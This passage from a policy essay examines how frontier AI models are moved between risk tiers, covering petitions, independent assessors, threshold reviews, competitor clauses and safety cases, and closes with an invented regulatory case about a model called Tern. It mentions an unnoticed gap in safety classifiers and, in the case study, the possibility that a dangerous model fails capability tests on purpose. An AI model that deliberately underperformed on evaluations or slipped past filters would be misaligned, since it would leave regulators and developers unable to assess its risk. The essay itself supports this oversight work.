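The monitoring has to be good enough to detect a failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. If a newly downgraded model had a gap like that, it could pass six months of monitoring without anyone learning how it was being misused. The return to the stricter tier should also be automatic. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for staff to clear serious internal alerts works in much the same way.

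The case for moving in steps is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Small-scale hacking attempts are common, so six months would produce plenty of data about them. Over the same period there might be no attempted biological attack, or one that nobody detects until people fall ill. The trigger would therefore have to be an earlier sign, such as a confirmed way around the filters. Even then, six months without incident would be better evidence for loosening cybersecurity rules than for loosening biological ones.

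### Who asks and who decides

In Europe, only a model's provider may ask for a reassessment. A broader rule, inferred from species law and the Toxics Release Inventory, would let outsiders petition for a move in either direction and require a reasoned answer within 90 days. If a national testing institute asked for an upgrade and got no answer in that time, the model would move up provisionally. Other petitioners would be entitled to an answer but not to an automatic upgrade. An unanswered request for a downgrade would leave the model's tier unchanged.

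OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose: the system tested, the tools it had, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A petition to change a model's tier could disclose the same information.

Competitors would have a reason to abuse this right, since a well-timed petition could slow a rival's launch. Outsiders also rarely see the best evidence. Restricting the automatic upgrade to a few public bodies with no commercial interest would prevent most of the abuse, but it would give independent researchers less influence, including those who find ways around safeguards.

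Separating the assessor from the decision-maker has the most support in published proposals. A sample framework from METR calls for independent assessments before and after a model goes on the market. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation to require testing, audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Its policy also suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

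The work could be divided as it is in drug law, where HHS assesses the science of a drug. The assessor would determine what the model can do, and the developer or regulator would decide what to do about it. The assessor must not depend on the developer for income. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

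The weak point of outside review is access to evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers couldn't check how the evidence led to the conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even an assessor who sees everything may not reach a firm answer. A second body can also delay decisions, as happened with hydrocodone, but Anthropic's policy would limit the delay by asking outside reviewers to comment within 30 days.

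The thresholds also need review. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, recommends classifying each model repeatedly from before training until after release, but every one of those classifications could use an outdated threshold. A fixed yearly review of the thresholds would also be useful, with any loosened threshold applying only to models first assessed after the change. This would prevent a company from keeping a model in a lower tier by loosening a threshold as the model approached it.

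However, AI changes a lot in a year, and some rewording corrects real mistakes. Anthropic's July 2026 revision, for example, addressed a case its earlier wording had left unclear. If developers could tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only at the yearly review, a threshold that was too strict by mistake could stay in force for up to a year, but that delay is tolerable because the rule would make changes easier to trust.

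### When the world has changed

A model can become less dangerous without changing. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. It also cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when the best AI can help people secure critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. If both forecasts are right, strict safeguards on that model will eventually restrict an ability that attackers already have and defenders have prepared for.

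Keeping the safeguards would then prevent little harm but still place a heavy burden on users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. If attackers can download an equally capable model, those limits mostly affect people with legitimate work to do.

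Stronger defences are a sounder reason than a rival's release to downgrade a model, because they reduce the harm from every model and testers can measure them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to hardened real-world systems, so testers could repeat the 2026 trials against 2028 browsers. If Astra failed those trials with the best tools available then, it might no longer meet the definition.

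A rival's release reduces how much harm one company can prevent on its own, but it doesn't make anyone safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that OpenAI's clause on competitors makes the risk the company will accept depend on other companies. It argues that a company should decide in advance how much risk to accept and set its safeguards accordingly.

Small additions to the risk can also accumulate. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 to 3 per cent. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.3 percentage points because some attackers find its model easier to use. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the chance from 3 to 4.5 per cent. The careless developer has saved the money and effort that proper safeguards require, and it no longer looks unusual.

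One way to limit this is to keep the model's tier and openly relax its safeguards. The public record would still show that the model has a dangerous ability, and the developer could restore the safeguards if circumstances changed. The wording of some thresholds already fits this approach, because they compare a model with a past baseline that a rival's release in 2028 can't change. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

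Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. Its risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

Whether the rival has released its model's weights also matters, because nobody can recall them. If the rival offers the model only through its own servers, it may add safeguards later, or a government may force it to withdraw the model. A relaxation based on such a rival should expire after perhaps six months unless the developer shows that the ability is still available. Once a rival has published the weights, the ability will stay available and the argument for relaxing is strongest. But if a careful developer responded by publishing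 its own weights, it could never restore its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes most misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, partly because developers can withdraw the models. A rival's release should therefore justify looser rules only for hosted access.

A minimum standard that ignores competitors would prevent a steady decline in safeguards, but a company that followed it alone could lose customers while preventing almost no harm. Anthropic's policy includes a commitment with the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This spreads good practice, but only a rule that binds all developers would help when every competitor is careless.

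### Tiers or case-by-case arguments?

Some people would replace tiers with a safety argument for each system, and Anthropic has moved a long way towards this view. Its recommendations for the industry still have capability thresholds, but a developer whose model passes one has to make a "strong argument" that particular attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendations describe measures the argument will probably need, but the developer may make its case another way.

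Dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into levels, as Anthropic observed when it stopped trying to define each level's tests in advance. The danger also depends on how a model is used. A very capable model in an isolated laboratory may pose less risk than a weaker one with access to a company's whole network. An argument can cover both points, while a fixed list of safeguards will include some that a particular model doesn't need and omit others that it does.

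*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, and warns that the tests that can show this are running out. If no test can show that a new model is below a threshold, every new model will end up in the top tier, and the tiers will no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

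Case-by-case arguments would also make a separate downgrade procedure unnecessary. When the evidence changed, the developer would revise its argument and safeguards together, without having to prove that the model had left a tier that described it only roughly.

The difficulty is deciding whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment. In a February 2026 report, it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Under Anthropic's current policy, such a verdict may influence the public and employees, but it can't delay a model. thezvi complains that in one risk report Anthropic concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions.

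A threshold is cruder than a safety argument but harder to argue away. Someone who writes a safety argument after the model exists already knows which conclusion would allow its release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers thresholds particularly valuable for dangers that haven't yet appeared, because they establish in advance when a developer must add safeguards.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks commonly require a test of the model's abilities before safeguards are added, then an analysis of the remaining risk or a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Drug regulation also combines two approaches. The FDA judges each new medicine on its own trials, and the DEA also places it in a schedule if people might abuse it.

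Combining tiers with case-by-case arguments is better than using either alone as long as thresholds still separate some models from others. The tier determines when a developer must produce an argument and how strong it must be, and the argument determines the safeguards. If every leading model eventually passes every threshold, the tiers will no longer distinguish between them, and the advocates of case-by-case arguments will be right. Independent assessors and published reasons would then matter more, because there would be no fixed list of safeguards to fall back on if an argument was bad.

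### An invented case

Suppose a company called Calder develops a model called Tern. A regulator sorts models into ordinary, guarded and strict tiers, and an independent assessor judges the evidence. The threshold for the strict tier is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The regulator treats a missed danger as 50 times as bad as a needless restriction, so a model belongs in the strict tier if the chance that it has this ability is above about 2 per cent.

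| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A routine test opens a review | Tern finds 61% of the faults in a set of laboratory procedures; the warning level is 60%, and the score could be wrong by 8 points |
| 8 March 2027 | Tern moves provisionally from guarded to strict, with a final finding due by 4 September | A version that rarely refuses scores 68% |
| 20 August 2027 | Final finding: strict | Repeats of the same test average 66%, no laboratory trial has finished, and the assessor puts the chance of the dangerous ability at 40% |
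| 10 January 2028 | The yearly review raises the warning level to 65% for models first assessed from then on | The test has flagged several models that later proved harmless |
| 14 February 2028 | Calder asks to move Tern down to guarded | Leaked test questions, a new training experiment, eleven months without known misuse, and a rival's downloadable model |
| 9 May 2028 | The regulator refuses, five days before its deadline | The assessor puts the chance at between 1.2% and 2.3% |
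| 1 August 2028 | The regulator moves Tern to guarded, with six months of monitoring | A study of the model's internal activity finds no sign that it failed on purpose |

The new warning level doesn't help Calder. Tern's original score of 61 per cent would no longer trigger a review, but the change applies only to models first assessed after it.

Calder's best evidence is that half of the original test's questions had leaked online, with answers, before it trained Tern, and that Tern does much worse on the other half. The strict finding relied almost entirely on that test, so the assessor sets the finding aside and returns to its pre-review estimate of a 10 per cent chance that Tern has the dangerous ability.

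That is still far above 2 per cent, so the decision depends on the training experiment. Calder trained a copy of Tern on a basic step in making a weapon, and the copy still failed nearly every attempt. The assessor believes that 95 per cent of harmless models would fail like this, but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models like Tern, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Ten of the dangerous models and 855 of the harmless ones would fail, so 10 of the 865 failing models, or 1.2 per cent, would be dangerous.

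But a dangerous model might also fail on purpose. If that possibility doubles the share of dangerous models that fail, from 10 to 20 per cent, the result becomes 20 out of 875, or 2.3 per cent, and the range now includes the 2 per cent bar. Calder is asking for the move and has the burden of proof, so it loses in May. It wins in August because the assessor returns to the lower figure after seeing the study of Tern's internal activity. A fourth run of the original kind of test would not have changed the assessor's mind.

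Calder's other evidence hardly matters. The eleven months without known misuse may be due to the strict safeguards in place at the time. The rival's model is not evidence of what Tern can do, though Calder could cite it in a separate request to relax particular safeguards temporarily.

After the move, Tern would return to the strict tier within a day if anyone confirmed even one way around the remaining filters. In October Calder asks to publish the weights, and the regulator refuses. Because nobody could reverse that release, the regulator treats a missed danger as 200 times as bad as a needless restriction, which lowers the highest risk it will accept to about 0.5 per cent. Tern's estimated risk of 1.2 per cent is above that limit, although it is low enough for a hosted model.
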